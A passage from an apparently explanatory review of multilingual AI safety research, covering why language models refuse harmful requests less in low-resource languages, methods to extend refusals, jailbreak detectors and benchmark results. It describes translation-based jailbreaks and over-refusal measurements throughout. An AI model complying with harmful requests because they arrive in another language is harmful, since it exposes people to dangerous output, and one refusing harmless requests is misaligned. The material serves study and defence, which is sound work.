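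The team measured how much of the English refusal signal remained in each language. They took the difference between the harmful and harmless means in English, r_en, and the same difference in the other language, r_ℓ, and calculated

retained signal = (r_ℓ · r_en) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%.

If the two means lie 5 points apart along the direction in English and 0.5 points apart in Hausa, Hausa retains 10% of the English distance. In the invented example above, the low-resource language retains 64%.

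With the literal translations, eleven of the twelve combinations of three models and four languages retained less than 10%. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27%. In six of the eleven, the figure was negative, meaning that harmful requests scored slightly lower on average than harmless ones. The models also assigned an average probability of only about 1% to a standard refusal phrase, though this measure misses refusals in unexpected words or in the wrong language.

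Results on the localized questions were similar. Swahili in Llama retained 28%, and every other combination stayed below 10%. This suggests that the weakness also affects people who write to a chatbot in their own language, and isn't limited to questions translated from English.

Oppong and colleagues, too, described the failure as one of routing, in which the models understand the request but don't connect it to refusal. Their best example is a fluent Swahili reply in which Mistral, another open model, complied with a harmful request it had evidently understood. Elsewhere, there is little evidence that the models understood. Native speakers who read the outputs found repetition, invented content and replies in the wrong language, and the Amharic text was often corrupted. Amharic also breaks into many more tokens than English, which may distort the activations before any safety-related processing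 happens. The team measured the retained signal at one fixed layer, in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and described its evidence as correlational.

### A model built for Indian languages

Most of the models in these studies were general-purpose models with little training in the languages where they failed. By contrast, the Indian company Sarvam AI built Sarvam-30B for English and the major languages of India. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, examined it in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They paired each harmful request with a harmless twin, which partly addresses the objection that a direction might track subject matter.

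In the middle layers, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages were nearly the same. Their cosine similarity was about 0.90, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. The signal was stronger in English, with a gap of 37.4 units between the harmful and harmless means, compared with 22 to 25 in the other languages. By Oppong and colleagues' measure, those languages retained a little over half the English signal, far more than the African languages they studied.

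The problem arose later in the network. When Sarvam-30B refuses, its activations change most in the last layers, and that change is almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction. Recognizing harm and writing a refusal are therefore separate steps, and one can work without the other. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, strongest in the late layers of Llama.

Kompella and Mahajan also suggested where the model's processing of the languages diverges. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. In a middle layer, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. In the last layer, at most two were. If each language relies on its own experts to turn a shared signal of harm into a refusal, safety training in English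 may not change the experts that other languages use. They called this a candidate mechanism because they had not shown that it causes the gap.

They did show that the harm signal can control refusal. Adding it at every step of the reply made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding it once had no effect on the output. They found the same drop in shared experts in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but did not test whether refusal builds up during a reply in that model.

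### How far the results fit together

The papers disagree partly because they use different measures. Retained signal depends on how far apart the harmful and harmless means are, while AUC also depends on how widely the scores scatter around them. Suppose a language retains 10% of the signal, so that the means are 0.5 points apart instead of 5. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the AUC is 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.25 and 0.64 with a standard deviation of 1. A language can therefore retain little of the signal and still have a high AUC, so both papers can be right about the same language.

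This can't account for the negative values. If harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones, the AUC should normally be below 0.5. Testing Qwen2.5 in Amharic and Swahili, Oppong and colleagues found slightly negative retained signals for the literal translations, while Aziz and colleagues found separation far above chance. One team used layer 16 and the other layer 15, so depth differed little. The teams used different requests, and Aziz and colleagues took their direction from ten languages instead of English alone, but neither team tested whether those differences are enough to explain the conflict.

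The choice of layer may matter more in other models. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, studied Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in a larger version of Qwen2.5. At the layer that worked best for English, the Bashkir refusal direction was at right angles to the English one, but the two lined up better several layers later. For Tajik, the best match came earlier. A study that looks at one fixed layer could miss these matches. Aziz and colleagues used layer 10 for Llama, while Oppong and colleagues used layer 16.

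Ivanova's results also suggest that the two explanations apply to different degrees in different languages. The model answered 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian and around 90% in Bashkir and Tajik, and the separation between harmful and harmless requests weakened in roughly the same order. Belarusian, which is close to Russian, behaved much like English with a weaker signal. In Bashkir and Tajik, the problem looked more like poor recognition of harm, but adding the English direction still roughly halved the share of harmful requests the model answered.

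That last result has a parallel in Hausa, where Oppong and colleagues found almost none of the English signal. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, supplied the signal artificially to a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which then refused nearly all harmful requests in Hausa and three other African languages, though the method failed in Arabic. The refusal mechanism seems to work in many languages once triggered, but harmful requests trigger it more strongly in some languages than in others, probably depending on how well the model learned each language in pretraining. If so, Shen and colleagues were right to look to pretraining, but weak pretraining in a language may often weaken the model's recognition of harm without removing it.

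These explanations come from studies of open models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters, because outside researchers can't read the activations of closed models such as GPT-4. Closed models may fail differently. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of closed-model families in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* and found that 22 were less safe in English than in low-resource languages.

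## Training and filters built since 2023 to extend refusals

If models refuse too little in Bengali because their safety training was in English, the obvious remedy is safety training in Bengali. Shen and colleagues' experiment with ten languages was discouraging, because the training helped high-resource languages most. Researchers have since tried other kinds of data, changed what the training rewards, edited finished models and put multilingual filters in front of them.

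A drop in the unsafe rate means little without an over-refusal rate, or at least some test of whether the model is still useful.

### Safety examples in more languages

Alongside MultiJail, Deng and colleagues published Self-Defence, a training method that needs almost no human work. They gave ChatGPT a few English examples and had it write more, for a total of 50 pairs of request and reply. In 30% of the pairs, the reply explained why a harmful request was inappropriate. The rest were ordinary questions with helpful answers. ChatGPT then translated the pairs into MultiJail's nine other languages, and the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on all 500 pairs.

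Averaged over those nine languages, the unsafe rate for plain requests fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. With the English jailbreak added, it fell from 80.92% to 60.00%. To see how the safety training affected general ability, Deng and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in the training data and tested each version on a smaller sample of MultiJail and on two sets of ordinary reasoning questions.

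| Share of safety examples | Safe replies, plain requests | Safe replies, jailbreak added | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.3% | 37.0% | 46.7% |
| 30% | 93.0% | 34.0% | 41.4% |
| 70% | 95.3% | 69.0% | 40.8% |
| 100% | 97.7% | 83.7% | 35.3% |

More safety examples made the model safer but worse at other tasks. On one of the two question sets, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 40% to 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers. Deng and colleagues suspected that the safety examples contained too little detail, because most only rejected the request and briefly explained why.

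The table also shows that, at the 30% share used in the main experiment, the safety examples gave no extra protection against the jailbreak. The fall from 80.92% to 60.00% with the jailbreak may therefore be due more to fine-tuning itself than to the safety examples, though the sample had only 30 requests per language.

When a model writes its own training data, the quality is limited by how well it knows the language. Native speakers can write better data, but recruiting them is slow and expensive, and few projects have covered the languages with the least text. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies published up to mid-2025. Of the safety datasets in those studies, 89.7% included at least one of the best-resourced languages, and 7.7% included any of the least-resourced ones.

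In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) at ETH Zurich tried to get around the shortage with automatic generation and a human check on a sample. A well-trained model often refuses even to translate a harmful request, so they had a model replace the words that make a request harmful with labelled blanks. The remaining text is harmless, so a model will translate it. The blanks can then be filled in the new language with generic harmful terms, local ones (such as the name of an extremist group known in that country), or harmless ones.

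The harmless version is the most useful part of the design because it pairs each request the model should refuse with a nearly identical one it should answer. The model therefore can't do well by reacting to the phrasing alone. The team produced more than a million training prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English requests. They built a separate test in 60 languages from 200 other requests.

Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers checked a sample in 11 languages. They rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels. They agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, often because a softened request still seemed harmful. Some of the refusals counted as over-refusal are therefore probably justified.

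The team mixed refusals (about 10% of the training signal) with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (16%) and ordinary instructions (the rest). After fine-tuning, they applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. The table gives results before and after both steps for three open models. The unsafe and over-refusal rates are averages over the non-English languages in the test.

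| Model | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 61.6 → 61.7 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 67.1 → 62.3 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 72.0 → 63.6 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

The unsafe rate fell sharply in all three, but Olmo refused seven times as many harmless requests as before. Llama's over-refusal rate reached 14.1% after fine-tuning alone, and the DPO step brought it back close to its original level. Llama's mathematics score still fell by over 15 points. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning was too aggressive and that the ordinary instructions in the training mix were not good enough to preserve mathematical skill.

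The same pipeline produced both the training data and this test, which probably makes the method look better than it is. Tests built by other people left less room for improvement. Llama's unsafe rate fell from 3.3% to 0.9% on MultiJail and from 0.8% to 0.5% on Aya, a multilingual red-teaming set, but rose from 4.4% to 6.1% on a test of toxic language.

### Copying the English preference for safe answers

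Translated training data contains errors, and DPO and similar methods are sensitive to them. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, proposed using the model's own behaviour in English as the guide. For each harmful request they take a safe answer and a harmful one, and measure how much more probable the model finds the safe one:

reward gap = log P(safe answer) / length of safe answer − log P(harmful answer) / length of harmful answer

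Lengths are in tokens. Dividing by length is necessary because harmful answers are usually longer than refusals, and each additional token makes an answer less probable. A gap of 1.58, Llama 3.1's average in English, means a typical token in the safe answer is e^1.58, or about 4.9, times as probable as one in the harmful answer. In Bengali the gap was 0.04, so the two were almost equally probable.

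Zhao and colleagues compared these gaps with how often Llama failed to refuse 100 harmful requests in each language.

| Language | Reward gap | Failures to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% |

The relationship is close but not exact, and in Qwen2.5 it is looser. Their method, multilingual reward gap optimization (MPO), trains the model to bring each language's gap up to the English one. For each example the training minimizes

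(β × gap in the other language − gap in English)²

where β is a constant, set to 1 or 1.5. If the English gap is 1.5, the Swahili gap is 0.1 and β is 1, the penalty is 1.96. Raising the Swahili gap to 1.0 cuts the penalty to 0.25. The English gap comes from the original model and stays fixed. A second term penalizes changes in the model's internal activations for English, so that it doesn't close the distance by getting worse in English.

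Zhao and colleagues built a small training set from 100 English requests. For each one, they paired a refusal written by the model with a harmful answer from an existing dataset, then machine-translated the pairs into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. They trained versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and compared MPO with eight other preference methods and ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The table shows Llama's failure rates on MultiJail.

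| Training | English | Bengali | Swahili | Average of six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 31.9% |
| DPO | 6.4% | 22.9% | 37.1% | 14.7% |
| MPO | 2.2% | 12.4% | 10.8% | 6.0% |

DPO barely changed the result for Swahili, much as Shen and colleagues' findings would predict. One of the other methods raised the average to 44%. MPO reduced failures in every language. After MPO training, Llama's average scores in the six target languages fell by less than a point on general knowledge and rose by 4.5 points in mathematics. These tests would reveal damage to the model's abilities, but not whether it had begun to refuse harmless questions.

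A larger problem with the headline result is that Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant replies as failures along with harmful ones, so their rates are not unsafe rates. When Neuwinger and colleagues ran the public MPO version of Llama through MultiJail with a different grader, its average unsafe rate in the nine non-English languages was 3.9%, compared with 3.3% for the original Llama. Graders differ in strictness, so this doesn't prove that MPO had no effect on harmful answers. But much of the original 31.9% may have been useless replies, and MPO may mainly have taught Llama to refuse clearly instead. That would help users, but it would improve safety less than the published figures suggest.

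A related approach needs translated requests but no sample answers in the target languages, which are the hardest part to write well. Bu and colleagues (2026) add a "consistency loss" to ordinary safety training. This loss penalizes a model when its internal representations of the same request in different languages point in different directions. A single training update can then cover several languages, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) identifies the parts of the network that carry refusals in high-resource languages and updates only those shared with other languages.

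### Editing and steering a finished model

Training changes most of a model's parameters, so it tends to disturb abilities unrelated to safety. Several groups have tried to change fewer parameters. Soteria (2025) traces harmful output in each language to particular attention heads, the components that relate one token to another, and adjusts only those heads. In layer swapping, a developer copies the layers that matter most for safety from a well-aligned model into a model that is good at a low-resource language.

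*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) edits a model's weights without any training. The method finds the small set of weights on which refusals seem to depend and directly calculates a correction to them. The correction moves the model's internal representations of harmful requests in low-resource languages toward the region where it refuses their English equivalents. In tests in eight languages, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gave fewer harmful answers and largely kept their scores for mathematics and general knowledge.

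The gate that Aziz and colleagues built acts on the model's activations while it answers and leaves the weights unchanged. They concluded that harmful requests in low-resource languages still score higher than harmless ones along the harmfulness direction, but too low to trigger a refusal. They therefore separated the decision about whether a request is harmful from the adjustment that produces a refusal.

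To decide whether a request is harmful, the method computes a harmfulness direction in each of ten high-resource languages and combines these directions into a ten-dimensional space. A simple classifier learns to tell harmful from harmless requests by their position in that space. The method then sets a threshold for each new language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples.

If a request scores above the threshold, the gate adds a fixed amount of the harmfulness direction to the model's activations. With the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, a request with activation (2, 1) scores 2.0. Adding 3v gives (3.8, 3.4), which scores 5.0. If a request scores below the threshold, the gate removes the activation's component along the direction so that the model is less likely to refuse by mistake. The amount added is derived from the high-resource languages and is the same for every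 language.

The researchers tested the gate on three open models in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The table gives averages over the six languages.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% → 62.7% | 13.5% → 20.2% | 15.3 → 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3% → 90.8% | 10.1% → 11.3% | 60.1 → 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% → 48.0% | 5.9% → 6.5% | 26.6 → 41.5 |
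| Average | 43.9% → 67.2% | 9.8% → 12.7% | 34.0 → 54.5 |

The difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests is a good measure, because a model that refuses everything scores zero. By that measure, an average of 54.5 points is a real gain over the unmodified models' 34.0. CAST, an earlier steering method, averaged 33.6 points with the same examples, no improvement over the unmodified models. Another, AdaSteer, averaged only 6.8, because it made the models refuse more than half of the harmless requests.

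Even with the gate, a third of harmful requests did not get a refusal, and for Llama the share was more than half. The 64 examples were also essential for Llama. With a threshold set from high-resource languages alone, its difference fell to 19.0 points, lower than with no gate.

Aziz and colleagues also report that the gate preserved the models' general ability, citing scores on a multilingual knowledge test that barely changed. But the test could hardly have shown a loss, because its questions have four options and the models scored between 23% and 35% before the change, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The gate adds at most about 2% to response time. It needs access to the model's activations, so the developer or anyone running an open model can use it, but a business that rents a closed model can't.

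### Filters outside the model

Guard models run separately from the chatbot, so they can't damage its abilities. Developers have built several for languages that earlier guards handled badly. PolyGuard (2025) covers 17 languages. Lemofouet and colleagues describe three others that rely on local material:

| Guard model | Languages | Training data | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard | nine, including Hindi and Thai | 386,000 examples adapted to local cultures, with checks by native speakers | better on non-English tests than guards trained on translated English data |
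| SEALGuard | nine, for Southeast Asia | drawn from a set of 266,000 local and translated prompts | 48% better than Meta's Llama Guard at stopping harmful prompts |
| LionGuard 2 | Singapore's languages | local harm categories and Singlish, which mixes English with other local languages | better than commercial moderation services across 17 tests |

LionGuard 2's developers found that adding naively translated training data made their filter worse. Another study in the same review seems to conflict with this result. Bell and colleagues (2025) compared multilingual toxicity classifiers with the simpler method of translating each message into English and using an English classifier. Translation performed better in most low-resource languages.

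The two results are compatible. Software that translates a low-resource language into English only has to preserve enough meaning for a good classifier to work, while translated training data has to resemble what people in Singapore type, and text translated from English usually doesn't. But translating first has a weakness too, because some harmful text changes meaning in English. An insult that depends on local history may look innocent to the classifier once translated.

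*One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly than most of these projects how a filter learns to ignore language. It describes MLJailDe, a detector specifically for jailbreak prompts. An ordinary multilingual classifier tends to group jailbreaks with other text in the same language, so the boundary it learns between jailbreaks and other prompts in English is of little use in Thai.

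To correct this, Jiang and colleagues needed the same jailbreaks in many languages. A language model translated each English prompt three times into each target language and then back into English. The researchers scored the translations and discarded those that had drifted from the original meaning or no longer did what the original did. This left 1,239 jailbreak prompts and 2,232 harmless ones in 11 languages. The detector's training objective groups jailbreaks together regardless of language, separates them from harmless prompts, and gives extra weight to jailbreaks in languages with few examples.

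They report an F1 score of 98.5%. F1 combines the share of jailbreaks that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is high only if both are. Even with this score, most of the prompts the detector blocks could be harmless if jailbreaks are rare. If both shares are 98.5% on data with the mix above, the detector wrongly flags about 0.8% of harmless prompts. Suppose, hypothetically, that one prompt in a thousand on a real service is a jailbreak. Among 100,000 prompts, the detector would then catch 98 or 99 of the 100 jailbreaks but also block about 830 harmless prompts, so roughly nine out of ten blocked prompts would be harmless.

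A jailbreak detector also doesn't address part of the problem, because a plain harmful question in Bengali contains no trick to detect. Plain questions got harmful answers from GPT-4 in 2023.

### When training weakens refusals

Some attempts to extend refusals have made models less safe. One group trained open multilingual models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini, a technique called distillation. Lemofouet and colleagues report that this can improve resistance to jailbreaks, but when the group used the refusals unfiltered, jailbreak success rose by up to 16.6 points. The loss of safety came from ambiguous replies, in which o1-mini neither clearly refused nor clearly answered. Filtering these out reduced the loss.

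Training unrelated to safety can also weaken refusals. This matters for low-resource languages because the universities and small companies most likely to build chatbots in them usually fine-tune an open model on ordinary text in the language. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) found that fine-tuning on a new language can make a model less safe even when all the data is harmless. The same happened with invented languages, so learning a new language may itself interfere with what the model learned about refusing.

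*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested how fine-tuning on harmless data in different languages affects refusals in three model families. It used LoRA, a popular low-compute method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Fine-tuning on translated data weakened refusals in all three families, but by very different amounts. A model could still refuse harmful requests when fine-tuned and tested in English, yet comply with many more of them when either step was in another language. The loss of safety had little connection with the model's general ability.

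Local developers could easily miss this. They would check that the chatbot writes well in their language and perhaps run a standard English safety test, and it could pass both. To find the problem, they would need a safety test in the language they had added, which doesn't exist for many languages. The same study released manually checked versions of SORRY-Bench, an English refusal test, in eight more languages.

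### Languages and models outside the experiments

Most languages will never have their own safety data, so it matters whether training in some languages improves refusals in others. Neuwinger and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they tested 60 languages, 16 of which were absent from training. The table gives unsafe rates before and after both training steps.

| Model | 43 languages in training | 16 languages not in training |
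|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

The improvement carried over almost completely on average, but many of the 16 languages outside the training data are European languages with a close relative in it, such as Galician (close to Portuguese) and Bosnian (close to Croatian). Two are from sub-Saharan Africa. For Apertus, the unsafe rate in those two fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% and from 11.1% to 6.9%, while the other 14 averaged 1.4% after training. The three African languages in the training data all ended below 1.5%, although two of them had started above 25%. For this model, at least, training on other languages was not a good substitute for including the language itself.

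Transfer can also increase over-refusal. Llama's average over-refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 4.8% in the languages it was trained on and from 4.0% to 6.8% in the other 16, though some of those 16 had few usable replies.

Other methods have had mixed results in new languages. MLJailDe's F1 score was 97.1% in languages it was not trained on, nearly as high as in its training languages. Aziz and colleagues calibrated their gate's classifier on one low-resource language and used it in another. Its F1 score stayed at 0.91 in Gemma but dropped from 0.80 to 0.63 in Llama.

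*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) introduced RefusEU, a refusal dataset in 12 European languages. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a Llama model trained on it and found no unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese. The refusal training may have transferred very well to those languages, or the model may be refusing nearly everything in them.

It is less clear how much these methods would help the chatbots most people use. Zhao and colleagues, Aziz and colleagues, and Neuwinger and colleagues all modified open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The exceptions are Deng and colleagues, who tested Self-Defence on the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and Faruna, who steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Larger models may also have less to gain. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* reported smaller reductions in harmful answers for models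 that were larger or already refused well.

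## Later measurements of the gap and why they disagree

Tests of newer models give conflicting results on whether the gap between English and other languages has closed. In some commercial models it has vanished or reversed. Elsewhere, models gave harmful answers to between a fifth and nearly half of the requests they had handled safely in English once those requests were translated. The results differ partly because the models and languages differ, and partly because each team worded its requests, counted failures and graded replies in its own way.

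### Harmful answers of little use

In February 2024, Souly and colleagues examined whether GPT-4's answers to translated requests were useful to an attacker. They started with the one Scots Gaelic example printed in Yong and colleagues' 2023 paper, a request about making a bomb. That paper showed only the beginning of GPT-4's reply. Souly and colleagues put the same request to the same version of GPT-4 and printed three full replies. All three began much like the original but continued with generic project advice and gave no usable information about explosives.

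Whether such a reply counts as harmful depends on the rule. Yong and colleagues required only one step toward the harmful aim, so a vague outline qualified. StrongREJECT, the test that Souly and colleagues built, measures usefulness instead. A model judge decides whether a reply is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

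score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model doesn't refuse, but its reply gets 2 out of 5 for being specific and 3 out of 5 for being convincing. The rescaled ratings are 0.25 and 0.5, and the score is 0.375.

To check these scores, the team paid five people to rate 1,361 replies to 17 kinds of jailbreak, including translation. StrongREJECT's scores were on average 0.01 higher than the human ones. A search for stock refusal phrases, which counts any reply without one as a success, gave scores that were 0.48 too high.

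The team also found a likely reason for the empty answers, which is that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Dolphin is an open model trained not to refuse, so a jailbreak can't make it more willing to answer, and any effect on the quality of its answers is easier to see. Across 37 jailbreaks, those that most often overcame refusals in ordinary models tended to damage Dolphin's answers the most. *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024), an article by the same team, called translation an "empty" jailbreak and advised researchers to spend less effort on it. Apart from two methods that use one language model to attack another, no jailbreak the team tested averaged more than 0.37 out of 1 against GPT-4o.

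The Scots Gaelic replication covered only one request. Yong and colleagues counted 224 harmful answers in that language, and nobody has shown how many of those also lacked useful content. Answers should also become more useful as models get better at writing in low-resource languages. Some replies do harm without helping an attacker, for instance by encouraging self-harm when a person asks about it.

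### Small gaps and reversed ones

Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain jointly tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The tests are probably older than that date suggests, because Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) links to a copy that Singapore's institute filed under June 2025.

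A model judge graded the replies first, and human annotators' labels overrode its labels where they disagreed. A reply was acceptable if it was both safe and relevant. On average, one model gave acceptable replies 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Results in the other languages stayed within about 10 to 15% of English. Mandarin and Japanese also lagged behind English. Because a reply could fail for being irrelevant, some of the gap may reflect poor command of a language.

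Differences on individual kinds of harm are larger than the average difference. On privacy, English did worse than several other languages, trailing the best by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on the same kind of harm, more than the gap between English and any other language.

Zhang and colleagues at Stanford ran a much larger test in May 2026. They gave MultiJail's 3,150 requests to 16 models from five companies. They ran most of the models at four levels of randomness, which gave 61 configurations, and sent every request to each configuration ten times, producing about 1.9 million responses.

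| Model family | Unsafe rate, lowest to highest configuration | Configurations weakest in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | none |
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | none |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | all 16 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | all 4 |

Grok and DeepSeek account for 20 of the 22 configurations that were less safe in English than in low-resource languages, so the reversal is not common to all model families. Grok's reversal is large, with an average unsafe rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's unsafe rate was only about 3% overall, which leaves little room for a gap in either direction.

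Zhang and colleagues read 300 pairs of replies from configurations that were weakest in English, and found that the models complied in detail in English but refused briefly in the low-resource language. They have no explanation for the reversal. When they repeated the test on XSafety, the test set from *All Languages Matter*, 22 of 53 configurations were again weakest in English, but this time 8 of them were GPT models. Whether a company's models look weaker in English or in other languages can therefore depend on the set of requests.

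Most of the models named in the results are smaller, cheaper versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the pattern may differ in the largest models.

In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several flagship models in 18 languages. GPT-5.2 had the highest multilingual safety score, 77.5%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (67%), Qwen3-VL (64%) and Doubao 1.8 (51.75%). The report gives Grok 4.1 Fast 45.97%, but this is probably a copying error. The same number appears as Grok's score for regulatory compliance, and the report ranks Doubao last of the five models, so Grok's score should be higher than Doubao's.

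These scores provide little evidence about low-resource languages because none of the 18 languages, which range from English, Spanish and Chinese to Hindi and Thai, falls in the low tier by share of Common Crawl. GPT-5.2 also scored 91.59% on a separate group of safety tests, mostly in English, but the 14-point difference does not measure the language gap because the two scores come from different evaluations.

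### Four reasons for an unsafe answer

Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method that exam boards use, because an unsafe rate doesn't show why a model failed. A pupil who gets a question wrong may be weak, or the question may be hard, and comparing many pupils on many questions helps to separate the two. Here the pupils are models, the questions are requests, and a correct answer is a safe one. The method estimates four main quantities. The values in this table are invented.

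| Quantity | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| θ (theta) | how safe the model is in general | 2.0 |
| β (beta) | how hard the request is to handle safely in English | 0.0 |
| γ (gamma) | how much harder all requests are in Swahili | 0.3 |
| τ (tau) | how much harder this request is in Swahili, beyond γ | 0.7 |

If we leave out two further terms, the odds of a safe answer are e^(θ − β − γ − τ) to 1. In English, γ and τ are zero by definition, so the odds are e^2 to 1, an 88% chance of a safe answer. In Swahili, the odds are e^1 to 1, a 73% chance. The general language effect alone would have lowered the chance only to 85%, so most of the drop in this example comes from something about this particular request.

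One of the two omitted terms measures how much more or less safe a model is in a given language than its English results predict. Outside English, it was mostly negative (less safe) for Claude and GPT and positive (safer) for Grok and DeepSeek. The other term accounts for some requests separating safe models from unsafe ones more sharply than others do.

Low-resource languages stood out on the fourth quantity, τ. It was larger than the general language effect for 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The requests with the highest τ were more often about physical matters such as theft and weapons than about abstract ones such as discrimination. A model can therefore have a small average gap and still fail to refuse certain requests in Swahili that it refuses in English.

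### Large gaps

Small open models differ from one another even on identical requests. Before applying their safety training, Neuwinger and colleagues found rates of unsafe responses in Bengali of 5.2% for Apertus, 20.8% for Llama and 44.3% for Olmo. In French, the rates for all three were between 7% and 9%. A study that tested only Apertus would have found no Bengali gap.

The largest drops in refusals are in West African languages. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, sent Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 14 harmful requests in each of five languages: English, Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. The model refused about 90% of the English requests and between 35% and 55% of those in the other languages.

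Some of that drop probably comes from the study's design, which changed the framing of the requests along with the language. The English requests were blunt. Faruna wrote the others directly in each language and placed the same aim in a culturally familiar setting, such as folklore or history. Faruna argues that language matters more than framing, but *TukaBench* (2026), a test for African languages, found more harmful answers to culturally grounded requests than to direct translations.

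Faruna's grading also favours English. A program searched the replies for English refusal phrases, so a polite refusal in Hausa could count as compliance. With 14 requests, each one moves the refusal rate by about 7 percentage points. If a model refuses 8 of 14, its true refusal rate could plausibly be from about 33% to 79%. The fall from English is too large to put down to chance, but the differences among the four West African languages could be due to chance.

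*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found almost no gap for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model in the same family, whose unsafe rate was 7 points lower in Yoruba than in English and 1 point lower in Nigerian Pidgin. It also found a wide gap in GPT-4o mini, which gave harmful answers to 18% of requests in English and 41% in Yoruba. The disagreement over Google's models seems more likely to come from differences between the two tests than from the newer model being much weaker in Yoruba than the older one.

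*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten models in far more languages, covering English and 78 low-resource ones. Its bypass rate is the share of requests answered safely in English that the same model answered unsafely in translation. This rate averaged between 21.9% and 44.4%, depending on the model.

Migone is vice president of research and innovation at Welo Data, according to a conference release from the company (2026). Welo Data sells language data services and stands to gain if developers worry about safety in other languages. Its *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) described what appears to be the same study ten months earlier, with 210,000 pairs of model and prompt, so the models are probably at least a year old. Still, Migone reports weaknesses that someone selling a service would leave out. The same language families looked risky in most models, but these also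 tended to be the ones where the translations broke down. However, models also differed in which languages were risky, and those differences remained after the study's controls.

### Counting only requests answered safely in English

Because models answer with some randomness, leaving out requests that a model already answers harmfully in English can make the measured gap misleading. The reason for leaving them out is that translation can't be to blame for those harmful answers.

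Suppose a model fails at random on 10% of requests in English and 10% in another language. A tester sends the same 1,000 requests in both languages.

| | Safe in translation | Harmful in translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Harmful in English | 90 | 10 | 100 |
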